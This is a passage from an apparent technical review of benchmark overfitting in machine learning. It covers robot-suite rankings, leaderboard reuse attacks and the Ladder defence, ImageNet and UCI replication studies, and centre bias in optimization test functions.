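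Kadam and Parsa report that SimplerEnv's results correlate strongly with real-robot results. Ide and colleagues compared SimplerEnv's ranking of five trained policies with published real-robot results and found a Kendall's τ of 0.60, which means two of the ten policy pairs were in the wrong order. With only five policies, unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.064, so the misranked policies mostly had fairly similar real success rates.

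They also tested whether moving the objects in SimplerEnv would better predict how the policies rank on real robots. τ stayed at 0.60, and the rank violation fell only to 0.056, a change that chance could easily explain. Moving objects clearly reveals differences between policies that the standard LIBERO states miss, but there is no good evidence yet that it predicts real-robot rankings better.

Results also depend on the execution horizon. X-VLA's success rate on SimplerEnv's simulated WidowX robot rose from 0% with a horizon of five to 94% with a horizon of 30. A ranking from simulation is unlikely to predict the ranking on real robots if the two tests use different horizons.

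Wu and colleagues' robot trials give a small example of a reversal. OpenVLA-OFT beats π0 on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus (69.6% to 53.6%). But on four real tasks, after further training on 50 demonstrations of each task, π0 succeeded in 41 of 80 attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 28. VLANeXt came first in both settings, with 51 successes on the real tasks. The trials took place in one laboratory and used new training data, so they do not show that LIBERO-Plus generally ranks these models in the wrong order.

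Larger tests on real robots are becoming practical. According to Kadam and Parsa, AutoEval resets the scene and detects success automatically, and its scores closely match those from human-run trials. RoboArena, which uses blind comparisons at seven institutions, ranked policies more accurately than a single central evaluation. Some researchers test policies inside video models that predict what a robot's camera would see, but Kadam and Parsa note that nobody has yet checked the resulting scores against real robots.

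Even a correct ranking by success rate can leave out differences in how robots move that matter to users. Higham and colleagues found that models with similar success rates under the same change in test conditions can move very differently. In one example, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and finished the task, which counts as a success just as placing it cleanly the first time would.

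## How a research community overfits a public test set

VLANeXt's developers used LIBERO-Plus to choose their design without training on its data. If a whole field does this for years, its methods can come to fit a public test even though no team has broken a rule. In this process, called community-level adaptation, papers report which methods scored well, later researchers build on those methods, and choices that happen to suit the test accumulate. Dehghani and colleagues give an example from the GLUE language tasks. Researchers found that training a model on MNLI before RTE and STS raised its scores on RTE and STS. This became common practice, which puts new methods that cannot use it at a disadvantage.

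Other problems can also make a public ranking misleading. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if someone collected fresh test items from the same source:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Likely result on fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test | A model has already seen the answers | That model's score falls sharply |
| Saturation | Most scores are close to the maximum | Most scores are still close to the maximum |
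| Badly chosen tasks | The source differs from what users need | The ranking stays the same and is still misleading |
| Community-level adaptation | Later methods fit chance features of the old items | Later methods lose more than earlier ones |

New test items from the same source cannot reveal overfitting to a feature that all items from that source share. For example, seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to compare two or more pieces of text, which favours some network designs over others. More tasks of this kind would favour the same designs, so only a test from a different source could reveal the overfitting.

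### How fast reuse wears out a test

Suppose a test has n items, each scored from 0 to 1, and researchers fix k methods before they see any results. A method's true score is its average over all the items that the source could supply, and its test score differs from this by chance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for this case:

P(at least one score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

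Setting the right side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)). With 10,000 items, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one method, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. Because the margin grows only like √(log k / n), a large test set can evaluate many methods.

This bound no longer holds if researchers choose each method after seeing earlier scores. Blum and Hardt's boosting attack shows how large the error can then become. In a competition with hidden yes-or-no answers, the attacker takes three steps:

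1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Submit a final list that gives the majority answer of the kept lists on each item.

With 4,000 hidden answers, a random list scores 50%, give or take 0.8 points, and the kept lists average about 50.6%. Each kept list is very slightly more likely than chance to be right on any item, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. After 1,000 random lists, the final list scores about 61%, while the best single list would reach only about 52.6%. After 4,000, the final list scores about 71%, though it would still score 50% on new items. Quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles the attacker's gain because the error now grows like √(k/n).

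Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder, a way of reporting scores that reveals less to the attacker. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is 0.01 and the best error so far is 0.25, the Ladder reports 0.25 for a submission with an error of 0.245, and 0.24 for one with an error of 0.237, because it rounds new scores to the nearest 0.01. Even without a margin, only about seven of 1,000 random lists would set a new record, so the attacker would have about seven useful lists to combine instead of 500. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the team chooses its submissions.

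A simulation of the attack used 4,000 answers to compute the public score and held back 8,000. The reporting rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, gave a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's score stayed within the error expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's rules, so it did little harm where little overfitting had occurred.

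The Ladder's protection has limits. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take about a million test items, although the Ladder may do better in practice. A participant can also defeat it by opening a new account for every submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses the scores the Ladder does release to build a prediction model step by step, each time keeping the feature behind the latest jump in the score. On randomly shuffled answers, the attack selected ten features that matched only by chance.

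### Rankings that survived years of reuse

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for such damage in two image classification tests that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures to collect new images, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. In percent, the new scores closely followed two straight lines:

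CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test. It would have corresponded to less than one if later models had gained mainly by fitting the old images. The leading CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. A few places changed at the top of the ImageNet ranking, where the leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

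Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They had asked paid workers to pick the images that belonged to each category. When they built a test from the images workers picked most often, average ImageNet accuracy rose by 2.1 points instead of falling by 11.8.

Their result is stronger evidence that the ranking survived than that no adaptation took place. They note that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the order intact. Harder images alone can also produce a slope above 1. In their simple model of image difficulty, a shift that lowers one classifier from 90% to 80% lowers another from 98% to about 95%, so the gap between them grows from 8 points to 15. This effect could hide a small amount of adaptation.

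Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because organisers split one hidden test set between the public leaderboard and the final ranking. A 2019 meta-analysis of more than 100 competitions by Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboard, as cited in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026).

Neither study shows whether working on ImageNet led researchers to designs that suit only ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* by building a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it, but of the same size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each. They chose unrelated categories that do not occur in ImageNet and selected web images by their captions, with no human labelling. They then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch, with the same tuning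 budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets.

This is strong evidence that the main advances on ImageNet were not specific to it. But the nine designs were landmarks from about a decade of progress, so most of the gaps between them were large, and an identical order is much less surprising than it would be among nine close competitors. Salaudeen and Hardt also cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, in which the order was not fully preserved on smaller and older image datasets, although accuracy there still correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet.

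According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), ImageNet rankings also stay largely the same whether the scoring rule allows a model one guess per image or five. But on robot and game suites, the choice of aggregation rule can determine which algorithm ranks first.

### Why the image tests held up

One explanation is that researchers behave somewhat like the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers respond only to clear improvements over the previous best score and ignore the other scores. If so, they get much less information about the test items than the boosting attack extracts.

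Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, add that the models are very similar. Across pairs of 66 ImageNet models, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made mistakes independently. If a test contains many easy images, two similar models benefit almost equally and keep their order. When two models are equally accurate, but one is right and the other wrong on a share q of the n images, the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(q/n). With ImageNet's 50,000 images, this is 0.17 percentage points at the observed 15% disagreement and 0.28 points at the 38% expected from independent mistakes.

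A test set can also support more models when the models are similar. The standard bound guarantees with 95% probability that ImageNet can measure about 257,000 models fixed in advance to within one percentage point. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among CIFAR-10 models from automated searches, including a search that used earlier results to choose later models. They leave open whether models are as similar outside image classification.

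Tuning on the test set also does less harm to a ranking when every method is tuned that way. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two small image- or signal-recognition datasets and three language tasks. They compared eight network designs on each dataset, with 30 random hyperparameter settings per design in each of 30 runs. Choosing the settings on the test data instead of separate validation data raised the average score by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When all eight designs were tuned on the test data, their order stayed the same on three datasets. On each of the other two, one pair of neighbours swapped places (Kendall's τ of 0.93). The top design stayed the same on all five datasets.

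When only one design was tuned on the test set, it overtook at least one competitor in 18 of 40 cases. On RTE, a language task, BERT rose from fifth place to third, although its design had not changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that rankings of models tuned on the test set can be useful as long as every model was tuned the same way. Their random search does not use earlier scores to choose the next settings, though, so the experiment leaves out the step-by-step learning that could make adaptation by a whole community more harmful.

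### What changes when a test reports many scores

The Ladder explanation assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as the best score. Suppose three models have errors of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. With equal weights, their average errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the third model sets no record. But it is the best so far for a user who cares only about the second task. If researchers pay attention to such partial records, many more submissions provide useful feedback.

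Allouah and Duchi calculated how many test items an organiser needs to keep the best reported score accurate under every weighting of d criteria. They assume the best possible reporting rule, which can include adding noise to the scores. For any fixed d, the required number of test items grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once d reaches some constant times log k, it grows like √k. For a million submissions, ln k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, so the difference can be large even though the theory leaves the constants open. The growth rate changes because the number of submissions that can each win by a clear margin under some weighting grows exponentially with d. Reporting only the name of the approximate winner under each weighting does not avoid the √k growth.

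They also attacked stored results from four collections of language tests. The attacker picks two language models with different strengths and builds thousands of routers, each of which sends every prompt to one of the two models by a random rule. As in the boosting attack, the attacker then combines the promising routers by majority vote. With single-score feedback, the attacker sees only new records for the overall score. With task-by-task feedback, the attacker sees a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. A false winner ranks first on the reused items but not on held-out items:

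| Collection | False winners, single score | False winners, task by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router ranked first on the held-out items in none of the 250 trials per collection. Requiring a clear improvement before releasing feedback reduced false winners, but not equally for both types of feedback. With a half-point margin on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% with single-score feedback but only to 66.8% with task-by-task feedback.

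These attacks are deliberate, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, and ordinary researchers do not combine random routers. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development. But their results show that good experience with a single ImageNet score is weak evidence about suites whose users study a score for every task.

### Whether this applies to suites of tasks

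The most important difference between ImageNet and a suite for imitation learning is the number of sampled units. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, while a suite may have a dozen tasks. Running thousands of episodes makes the scores on those tasks more precise but adds no new tasks. That is fine for someone who only wants a policy for Hopper. But recommending an algorithm for general use involves a claim about tasks outside the suite, and the sample size for that claim is 12. The bound for 100 methods fixed in advance then allows an error of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large to be useful.

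That is a worst case, but a milder example is also worrying. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a method, all equally good on average across the tasks anyone might use. On any one task, each variant's score differs from that average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of the 20 will look about 0.11 better than average on a suite of 12 tasks, but only 0.002 better on 50,000 tasks. This false gain is smaller if the variants are very similar, because their scores then vary together.

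Suites for language reward models are closer to ImageNet in this respect, because their sampled unit is a prompt. With RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, the bound for 1,000 fixed models is about 4 points, which is small enough to separate good models from poor ones but too large to rank the leaders. The bound also does not cover models whose developers have studied earlier scores. This exclusion seems to matter, because there are signs that some developers fitted their models to RewardBench.

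New test items are also harder to obtain for robot suites than for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues could return to the photo website that had supplied ImageNet's images and repeat the selection. Designers of robot suites usually choose or build each task by hand, so there is no obvious source of new ones. Minari's regenerated D4RL data could reveal overfitting to the old recordings but not to the tasks, which are the same. LIBERO-Plus deliberately changes the conditions, so a lower score there could come from adaptation to LIBERO, harder conditions or both.

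This field's closest equivalent to ImageNot is less reassuring. MBPO beat SAC on the Gym control tasks but lost to it on the DeepMind ones. This may be partly because MBPO's designers developed it on Gym, but the two suites differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Researchers also get much more feedback from a simulator than from a leaderboard. They can run it on their own computers as often as they like, look at the score on each task and watch the policy fail. Every laboratory can do this independently, which resembles the case in which unlimited accounts defeat the Ladder. Laboratories can also see each other's results for each task in published tables. A suite with 12 tasks has more criteria than ln 1,000 (about 7), but this does not prove that the suite is past the transition, because Allouah and Duchi's constant is unknown.

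Similarity between methods probably offers less protection too. Dehghani and colleagues examined seven algorithms on RL Unplugged, a collection of offline RL tasks. The average Kendall's τ between the ranking on one task and the overall ranking was about 0.49 for the 46 Atari games and 0.54 for the nine control tasks. The scores of methods as different as the Decision Transformer and ACT do not improve and worsen together when the tasks or data change, and each of these two won easily on one of JumpStart's door-opening datasets. Small variants of one algorithm may be much more alike, so similarity could still limit overfitting from tuning a single method.

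Finally, teams often tune methods unequally. A team may tune its own method on the suite's true reward but run older methods with default settings or copy their published scores. This resembles the case in which Fregonara and colleagues found that ranks changed often, rather than the case in which everyone tunes on the test.

### Whether simple policies can exploit a suite

One could object that these methods are too simple to overfit a benchmark suite. An imitation learning algorithm may have only a dozen settings, and it trains a new policy from scratch on each task, so it has no obvious place to store information about the test. Recht and colleagues similarly suggest that standard training on ImageNet may produce too few distinct models for reuse of the test set to cause much overfitting.

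The argument has a mathematical basis, but it gives a useful guarantee for a simple method only when the test has many items. Suppose a method has 12 settings with eight possible values each, which gives 8¹², or about 69 billion, versions. The bound for fixed methods can cover all these versions at once, so it still holds if researchers choose one after seeing the test. With 50,000 items, the largest likely error is 1.7 points. With 12 tasks, the formula gives an error above 100 points, so it doesn't limit how wrong the score could be.

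A single choice can also exploit a feature that many tasks share. GAIL's always-positive reward helps on tasks such as Hopper, where longer episodes earn higher scores. Dehghani and colleagues point out that the standard Atari simulator is fully deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses without reacting to the screen. Neither trick needs a complicated policy, and testing on new tasks with the same feature would not reveal either one.

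The objection applies more strongly to the boosting attack, which needs a method that can produce almost any combination of answers. A normal learning algorithm can't produce such arbitrary combinations of successes and failures, so √(k/n) probably overestimates the error for most suites.

None of these replication studies measured how much researchers in reward learning or imitation learning have collectively overfit their benchmarks. Measuring this would require creating new tasks from the same source as an established suite and checking whether performance drops more on them for later methods than for earlier ones. It would also help to know how many variants teams tried before publishing, and how often different methods succeed and fail on the same tasks. Without these numbers, the image results cannot show how much of the reported progress on a suite of a dozen tasks would carry over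 to new ones.

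## What happened with shared machine learning datasets

The UCI repository is a collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. Unlike ImageNet, which is one very large test, it resembles a suite of robot tasks, because papers usually compare algorithms on several of its datasets and combine the results. Most of these algorithms are classifiers, which assign each item to a category. The datasets cover subjects such as hepatitis, mushrooms, votes in the US Congress and chess endgames, and many are small. Iris, one of the best known, has measurements of only 150 flowers. UCI has counted more than 38,000 citations of the repository since 1998. Critics of the repository asked whether the datasets were good tests and whether the field's methods had come to fit them. They found much more evidence on the first question than the second.

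### Simple rules and small gaps

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, compared two programs on 16 datasets, 14 of them from UCI and two of them altered versions of those. C4 builds a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about an item. 1R uses a single attribute, such as one blood test or one vote. Holte trained both on a random two thirds of each dataset, tested them on the rest and repeated this 25 times. The table gives average accuracy in percent for seven of the datasets, next to the score for always guessing the most common category:

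| Dataset | Most common category | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Hepatitis | 79.4 | 76.3 | 81.2 |
| Iris | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Congressional votes | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

Over all 16 datasets, 1R was 5.7 points behind C4. Without soybeans and chess, the gap was 3.1 points. On some datasets, such as Iris, one attribute was nearly enough to predict the class, which left little room for a better method. On others, such as breast cancer, even C4 hardly improved on guessing.

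C4 still beat 1R on all 16 datasets, though the gap was smaller on easy data. A ranking is more likely to reverse when the methods are closer in accuracy. A third of Iris is 50 flowers, so on a single split one flower changes accuracy by two percentage points, far more than the 0.3 points between C4 and 1R.

Easy datasets may also be realistic. Holte judged that nine of the 16 represented, or very likely represented, problems that arise in practice. Only the chess and soybean data seemed to have attributes that people had designed to make learning easier, and 1R did worst on those two. Holte concluded that the collection represented a common class of real problems but left out hard ones, such as predicting the structure of proteins. Later critics cited the study as proof that UCI was an easy and limited sample, which is fair with respect to the missing hard problems.

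Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, extended the argument to linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates categories with a straight line or plane. For ten randomly chosen datasets, Hand looked up the best published error rate and calculated

share of the achievable gain = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ − m₂),

where m₀ is the error rate of always guessing the most common category, m₁ that of the linear method and m₂ the best one published. The share was about 85% or more every time. On a dataset of image segments, the three error rates were 76%, 8.3% and 1.4%, which gives 67.7/74.6, or 91%.

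By the same figures, the linear method made nearly six times as many errors as the best one. Friedman (2006) pointed this out in *Comment* and argued that the ratio of errors determines the financial cost, because a machine that misreads twice as many zip codes costs the post office twice as much. In six of Hand's ten datasets, the linear method's error rate was at least 45% higher. Friedman agreed that most published comparisons were weak evidence but denied that progress was an illusion. In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that the field had made substantial advances and questioned only whether they were as large in practice as researchers often claimed.

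Hand also described a lead that faded over time, using data on personal loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. A decision tree built on early customers at first beat linear discriminant analysis on later ones, but its advantage began to disappear around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank could not have known how the early ones turned out, and could not have used either model, until about the time the tree's lead began to fade. A random split of the early data would have hidden the problem, because the training and test customers would have come from the same period. The example is clear, but it covers only one dataset and two methods.

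### False discoveries without adaptation

Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, worked out how often shared datasets would produce differences that do not exist. One study had compared 14 variants of several algorithms with a default classifier on 11 datasets. That makes 154 significance tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the methods are equally good. The expected number of false alarms is

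154 × 0.05 = 7.7,

and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁵⁴ = 99.96%.

Each test would need a threshold of about 0.0003 instead of 0.05 to bring this chance down to 5%. The 99.96% is only a rough guide because tests that share data are not independent, but the expected number of 7.7 is the same whether or not they are independent.

The same thing can happen across a field. Suppose 100 researchers separately compare algorithms A and B, which are equally good on average. About five will find a difference that is significant at the 5% level, and about one will find a difference at the 1% level. If the other researchers don't publish, readers will see only the significant results, some of which may favour A and others B. These false findings come from selective publication rather than community-level adaptation, because nobody changed a method in response to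 a score.

Repeating an experiment would normally expose such errors, but running the same program on the same data gives the same answer, and splitting the data differently does not help much. Salzberg argued that a real replication needs new data.

Each setting tried during tuning is a hidden extra test, so someone who tries ten settings should use a significance threshold of about 0.005. Salzberg cites a survey of 43 neural network papers in leading journals, of which only three used separate data for tuning. An established algorithm may also have already been tuned on public datasets, and no one can tell how much.

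As remedies, Salzberg proposed that researchers tune on a reserved part of the training data, fix every choice before they see the test data and tighten the significance threshold when they run many tests. Salzberg also wanted curators to keep adding datasets, and suggested using artificial data to show where an algorithm is strong or weak. To compare two classifiers on one dataset, Salzberg recommended counting only the items that exactly one of them gets right. If classifier A is right on 35 of 50 such items, the chance that two equally accurate classifiers would give a result at least that good for A is 0.3%. If A is right on 30, the chance is 10%, so the evidence is too weak to support a ranking.

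### A contest between 179 classifiers

One way to avoid choosing datasets selectively is to use nearly all of them. Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, began with UCI's 165 classification datasets and dropped 57, mostly because they were too large or in an unusual format. They added four of their own and counted some datasets more than once because they came with several sets of categories. They then ran 179 classifiers from 17 families on the resulting 121 datasets. They concluded that random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees, were clearly the best family. But they also reported that the best random forest was not significantly better than the runner-up, a support vector machine, which separates categories by the widest possible margin.

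Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, found two faults in the experiment. For 102 of the datasets, half the examples used in the final test had already served to choose the settings. And if a classifier crashed on a dataset, the average simply left that dataset out, so the classifiers had not all faced the same test. Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the averages for the top eight classifiers, using only datasets that all eight had completed. The five best were:

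| Classifier | Published accuracy | On the shared datasets | Failed datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 81.96 | 81.84 | 7 |
| Random forest, tuned | 82.30 | 81.78 | 1 |
| Random forest, fixed settings | 81.93 | 81.58 | 1 |
| Random forest, parallel version | 81.96 | 81.32 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 81.81 | 81.30 | 2 |

The neural network now leads by 0.06 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful, and it also failed most often. All eight classifiers are within about one point of each other. The three random forests are the same program with different wrappers and settings, so they don't count as three separate successes for random forests. The new averages do not correct the tuning fault, and its effect on the order is unknown. It may have put the random forest with fixed settings at a disadvantage, because that one was not tuned.

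On the 119 datasets that both methods completed, the parallel random forest beat the support vector machine on 56 and lost on 55, with an average lead of 0.007 points. An author could therefore pick 50 UCI datasets on which the random forest wins, or 50 on which it loses. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, notes that researchers who choose the problems for their own method can turn a test of average performance into a test of its best performance. Lopsided results can also occur without bad intent. If an author drew ten datasets at random from the 111 with a winner, one of the two methods would win at least eight about one time in ten.

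The same random forest was significantly better than C5.0, a decision tree program (p = 0.0001). The more than 100 datasets in the collection were enough to separate good methods from weaker ones, but not to rank the best ones.

### Repairs to the collections

Using every dataset does not help if some of them test the wrong thing. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a UCI dataset on liver disorders whose task was to predict how much a person drinks from five blood tests. The last column only marked which rows were for training and which for testing, but many highly cited papers mistook it for the category to predict. Their scores were therefore unrelated to liver disorders or drinking, much as an agent's return can be unrelated to its learned reward. Longjohn and colleagues, who help run the repository, also report that several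 versions of the Iris dataset were in circulation, so published scores on it are not always comparable.

*Towards UCI+* (Macià and Bernadó-Mansilla, 2014) proposed a more deliberate design for the repository. According to Fernández-Delgado and colleagues' summary, Macià and Bernadó-Mansilla objected that the choice of datasets can decide which method looks superior, and that researchers tune their own method carefully but run its rivals with basic settings. Nobody knows the highest accuracy a dataset allows, so a low score may be due to the classifier or the data.

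Complexity measures address part of this. They measure how hard a dataset is, for example by how much its categories overlap, and would let an author report the kind of problem on which a method wins. The accuracy of Holte's one-attribute rule can serve as a simple complexity measure. When Holte fitted and scored the rule on the whole of each dataset, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the median accuracy published for other methods if the chess data were left out. Including chess lowered the correlation to 0.77, so a measure like this can fail on the datasets where methods differ most.

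Curated suites are another fix. OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets and results, offers a standard selection of 72 classification datasets. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked by hand 1,053 datasets from this selection and 12 other benchmark studies, and kept 51. Only nine of OpenML's 72 met their criteria. They removed duplicates, images converted into tables, artificial data and datasets that nobody had published for a real prediction task. They also removed data outside their scope, such as datasets with fewer than 500 training examples, so not all of the 1,002 they removed are bad.

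TabArena's rankings depended heavily on the evaluation procedure. With ordinary tuning, CatBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, came first, as it had in earlier work. When Erickson and colleagues averaged the predictions of several tuned versions of each model, three other models, two of them neural networks, moved ahead of CatBoost on the same 51 datasets. When they chose settings on a single held-out portion of the training data instead of several portions in turn, the ranking favoured models that already combine several predictors internally. TabPFNv2, a pretrained neural network, led on the 33 datasets small enough for it to handle. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the rejected datasets, so it is still unclear how much bad data had distorted the earlier rankings.

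Careful selection also leaves fewer datasets. *Position* (2026) splits the 51 into 30 with two categories, 8 with more than two and 13 that require predicting a number. A ranking for problems with more than two categories would therefore rest on eight datasets. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and ask for more data. They have a team of maintainers who can correct faults and add models, and they store every model's predictions so that others can compare a new method without rerunning the old ones. But the datasets are public, so maintenance alone does not stop researchers from fitting their methods to these datasets.

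### Whether the field overfitted the collection

Hand expected researchers to overfit both the individual UCI datasets and the collection as a whole, more so as the collection grew in popularity. Salzberg similarly feared that researchers would tailor algorithms to the public datasets, for example by designing them to handle missing values well because those datasets have them, even if other problems do not. Both fears are reasonable, but neither Hand nor Salzberg measured the effect.

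The faults that critics documented have causes other than adaptation. Holte's datasets were easy from the start, the mislabelled liver column would have misled the first person to use it, and the flawed tuning in the comparison of 179 classifiers took place within a single study. Fresh data could reveal adaptation, as with ImageNet, but they are harder to collect for UCI datasets, one of which records the votes of an earlier Congress. UCI's history is therefore good evidence that a popular collection can be a poor sample of problems, but it provides almost no evidence about how strongly a field adapts to such a collection.

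### Which lessons apply to decision tasks

A UCI dataset corresponds to one task in a suite for imitation or reward learning, so the leading algorithms should be hard to rank there too. With 119 datasets, the random forest and the support vector machine were still tied. Even JumpStart has only 114 datasets, and most suites for robots and games are far smaller. The case for simple controls also carries over, since behavioural cloning and a reward of zero can show how much an elaborate method adds to a score, as 1R did for classifiers. Crashed training runs also need to count, or each algorithm will be measured on a different test.

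Some of the statistical remedies are harder to apply to reward learning and imitation learning. Salzberg's test treats the items as independent, but the steps of an episode are not, because a robot's action changes what it sees next. A classifier's user can also set aside labelled examples for tuning, whereas someone who trains a robot by imitation usually has no reward for scoring held-out attempts.

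Simulators have one advantage over fixed UCI datasets such as Iris, with its 150 flowers. A simulator can easily supply more episodes and altered scenes, though not new kinds of task.

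## What happened with optimization test problems

Researchers can shift or rotate an optimization test problem without changing the rest of it, so they can check for fitting much more directly than UCI's critics could. An optimization algorithm searches for a function's optimum, the input at which its value is lowest. In black-box optimization, the algorithm has no access to the function's formula. It evaluates the function at one point at a time and uses the values so far to choose the next point. Experimenters usually know the lowest value of an artificial test function, so they can measure an algorithm's error, the gap between that value and the best one it found.

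| Collection | What it contains | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CEC sets | Usually 10 to 30 artificial functions; 22 engineering problems in 2011 | Error after a fixed number of evaluations |
| BBOB | 24 artificial functions, each in many versions | Evaluations needed to reach a target |
| MIPLIB 2017 | 240 benchmark problems from universities and companies | Running time |

The CEC sets come from competitions at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation. Evolutionary algorithms maintain a population of candidate points, vary them partly at random and keep the better ones. BBOB stands for Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking. MIPLIB is a collection of mixed-integer programs, which are problems of minimising an objective under linear constraints when some variables, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers.

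Hooker's *Testing Heuristics* (1995) describes two selection effects that make test problems and algorithms suit each other. Test problems usually first appear in a paper whose new algorithm solves them well, so the collection fills up with problems that suit existing algorithms. Once the collection is standard, an algorithm with different strengths scores poorly on it, and its inventors are less likely to publish it.

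### When the optimum is in the middle

Many classical test functions have their optimum at zero, in the exact centre of the search region. Suppose the region runs from −100 to 100 and the function is x². Method A divides its current x by ten at every move and remembers the best point so far. Method B tries a step of 30 to each side, moves if that lowers the function, and halves the step if neither side is better. Both start at 80. Now shift the function to (x − 30)², which has the same shape but its optimum at 30. The best errors after six moves are:

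| Function | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.0000000064 | 1.56 |
| (x − 30)² | 484 | 0.39 |

Method A easily beats Method B on the first function because repeatedly dividing by ten leads to zero, which happens to be the optimum. On the second, Method A jumps from 80 to 8, past the optimum, and every later move takes it further away. Method B works about equally well on both because its rule does not refer to zero.

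In real algorithms, this pull toward zero, called centre bias, is harder to see because the formulas are more complicated. *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) tested 90 published methods for it on 13 classical functions with 30 variables. Each method had 50,000 evaluations per run and 20 runs per function. Kůdela then shifted every function by 10% of the width of its search region, repeated the runs and divided the new average error by the old one. A method without centre bias should have a ratio near 1. Kůdela called a method biased if the geometric mean of its 13 ratios was above 10, and 47 of the 90 methods met that criterion.

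The bias can reverse a ranking. L-SHADE, a strong evolutionary algorithm from 2014, had a mean ratio of 1.03, while the mean ratio for RKO, a method from 2021, was about 74,000. On the original functions, RKO had the lower error on six, L-SHADE on three, and they tied on four. On the shifted functions, L-SHADE had the lower error on all 13. On Rastrigin's function, which has many local minima, RKO's error rose from practically zero to 29.9, while L-SHADE's rose only from 10.8 to 11.0.

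A method can have a large ratio and still have a small error. On the simplest function, RKO's ratio was 130, but its error rose only from 0.00000001 to 0.0000013. Some biased methods also do well on shifted problems. The Marine Predators Algorithm had a ratio of 106 in Kůdela's test, yet its inventors ranked it second of nine methods on CEC 2017's ten-variable functions. The test shows that results on the classical functions overstate what these methods can do, which is a weaker claim than the one in Kůdela's title.

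The bias also became more common over time in Kůdela's data. None of the 23 methods from before 2012 was biased, but 24 of the 26 from 2020 to 2022 were. The Grey Wolf Optimizer, an early biased method from 2014, has thousands of citations and many variants. Researchers identified its defect in 2019, but others still use it in comparisons. The bias may have spread because inventors kept whatever scored well on the classical functions or borrowed formulas from earlier biased methods. Either would be community-level adaptation, and this is the clearest sign of it in the fields considered so far. However, the 90 methods come from public code collections, so they may overrepresent fashionable methods.

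### Which algorithms change places

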